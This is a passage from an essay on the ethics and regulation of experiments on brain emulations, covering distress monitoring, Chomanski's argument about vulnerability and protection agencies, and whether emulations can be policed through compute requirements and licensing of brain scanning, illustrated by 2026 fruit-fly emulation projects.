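The proposal's ideas about monitoring transfer better. Programs would alert a person to signs that a system was distressed, wanted help, or wanted to leave or shut down permanently. That person should not belong to the team running the experiment, which has a reason to ignore alarms. But a voluntary policy leaves the developer free to choose the monitor and ignore their advice.

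Researchers would also debrief a system after deceiving it, by explaining that the bad events in the experiment weren't real. According to the proposal, this adds little if the interaction ends straight afterwards. It would do almost nothing for a copy about to be deleted. Debriefing also wouldn't excuse hiding the shocks from Ruth's copies beforehand, because the *Belmont Report* allows researchers to withhold information only if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.

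### Chomanski on vulnerability

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) is sceptical of review boards in general. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. Vulnerability falls if more people can supply what the being needs, or if rules limit their freedom to refuse. An emulation is extremely vulnerable because whoever controls the computer it runs on controls its body, surroundings and survival.

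Chomanski uses a thought experiment to answer whether it is wrong to create such a being. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a person with a good chance of a decent life. But the person will carry an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change their moods and intelligence, or kill them, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always did what justice requires, but accepting would clearly be wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether he could accept depends on what stops people like him from abusing their power.

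Chomanski concludes that institutions should make it profitable to protect emulations, because he thinks regulators are no more selfless than scientists. He warns that industry might capture a licensing system. He also cites studies in which child protection investigations produced no measurable improvement in children's wellbeing, and notes that there are no workable criteria for judging whether IRBs protect their subjects. He prefers a competitive system in which humanlike emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose among countries competing for their taxes.

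This might work for an emulation with a job and an internet connection, but Ruth's copies exist for 29 minutes of real time, earn nothing, and can contact an agency only if the laboratory lets them. The most vulnerable emulations would therefore be the least able to hire one. Chomanski is right that nobody has shown that IRBs work, but the same is true of protection agencies for emulations.

Chomanski accepts that emulated animals couldn't hire anyone. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse. He recognises that these people would then profit from abuse, and hopes that liability insurers might limit the problem. Proof is a bigger difficulty, because a laboratory that deletes its copies and records leaves little evidence. Lawsuits would work only if the law also required laboratories to keep complete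 logs.

His definition suggests a more modest reform, in which an independent host would run the emulation and the laboratory could submit experiments but could not start, alter or delete a copy by itself. The copies would depend on two organisations with different interests. This wouldn't resolve Chomanski's worry that everyone involved is imperfect, but both organisations would have to fail before a copy came to harm.

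### Enforcing rules on software

All these proposals need a way to find out who is running an emulation. Animal review can rely on physical facts. Mice need cages, food and people to look after them, so 400 of them are hard to hide for long. The Directive also requires breeders, suppliers and laboratories to be authorised, and experiments must normally take place on authorised premises. Inspectors must visit at least a third of the laboratories each year, some of them without warning. In the United States, a university that breaks the PHS Policy risks losing federal money.

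The fruit fly models of September 2026 had none of these constraints. The Janelia research campus had released its wiring map under an open licence. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that one programmer reduced the wiring to a file of about 23 megabytes and packed it into an add-on for the game Minecraft, so every player who installs the add-on gets a copy. *FlyBrain*, by the programmer snedea, is a model of 139,255 neurons that runs when someone opens a web page. The user can feed the simulated fly or startle it by touching it.

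One of these projects slightly resembled the emulated-mouse study. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), the software engineer Alex Wormuth livestreamed an attempt to train a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game Doom. When the player's character took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells "as reinforcement". In living flies, cells of this type carry a punishment signal. Wormuth's experiment in learning from punishment had no review, though the Directive would not have required one for living flies either.

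Nobody has good reason to think that the simulated fly suffered. Mineault explains that the wiring map records how many connections two neurons share, but not exactly how strong each connection is, how long its signals take, or how each neuron behaves electrically. Programmers have to guess or fit these values. But the same distribution methods would work just as well for a model that could suffer.

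In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) counts hundreds of such demonstrations and feels uneasy about them, although he thinks the models are probably not sentient. He doesn't want anyone to stop, but he would like people to start treating the models with some respect and gratitude, so that the habit exists before someone emulates a cat or a baby. Customs like this don't need inspectors, but they restrain only people who already care.

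Some emulations will be easier to control because they need so much hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and would run at up to about five times normal speed. Running Ruth's 400 copies at the same time would take the equivalent of at least 4 million H100s. A hobbyist couldn't do this at home, and inspectors could visit the few data centres that could, much as they visit animal laboratories.

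Experiments on emulated mice would be harder to detect. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If computing needs scale with neuron count, an emulated mouse would require about 8 to 33 of the same chips, which a small company could rent. At five times normal speed, the company could run all 400 copies one after another in 160 days. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, but a few rented machines among thousands wouldn't stand out.

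Some controls would still work. Funders could refuse money, and journals could refuse papers, unless a committee had approved the experiment. That would influence university scientists, but not hobbyists or companies that keep their results private. Firms that rent out computers could ask customers whether they are running an emulation, but customers could lie. An inspector who got access could learn more than in an animal laboratory, because a complete log would record everything that happened to every copy.

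Regulation would probably work best at the scanning stage. Mapping a brain takes electron microscopes, large teams and years of checking, so only a few institutions can do it, and an authority could license them as it licenses breeders of laboratory mice. It could also require them to keep a finished emulation on approved computers and let outside scientists submit experiments to run on it. This would conflict with the openness that made the fly map so useful. But the authority has to decide whether to restrict access before an emulation is published, because a laboratory can't recall copies released under an open licence.
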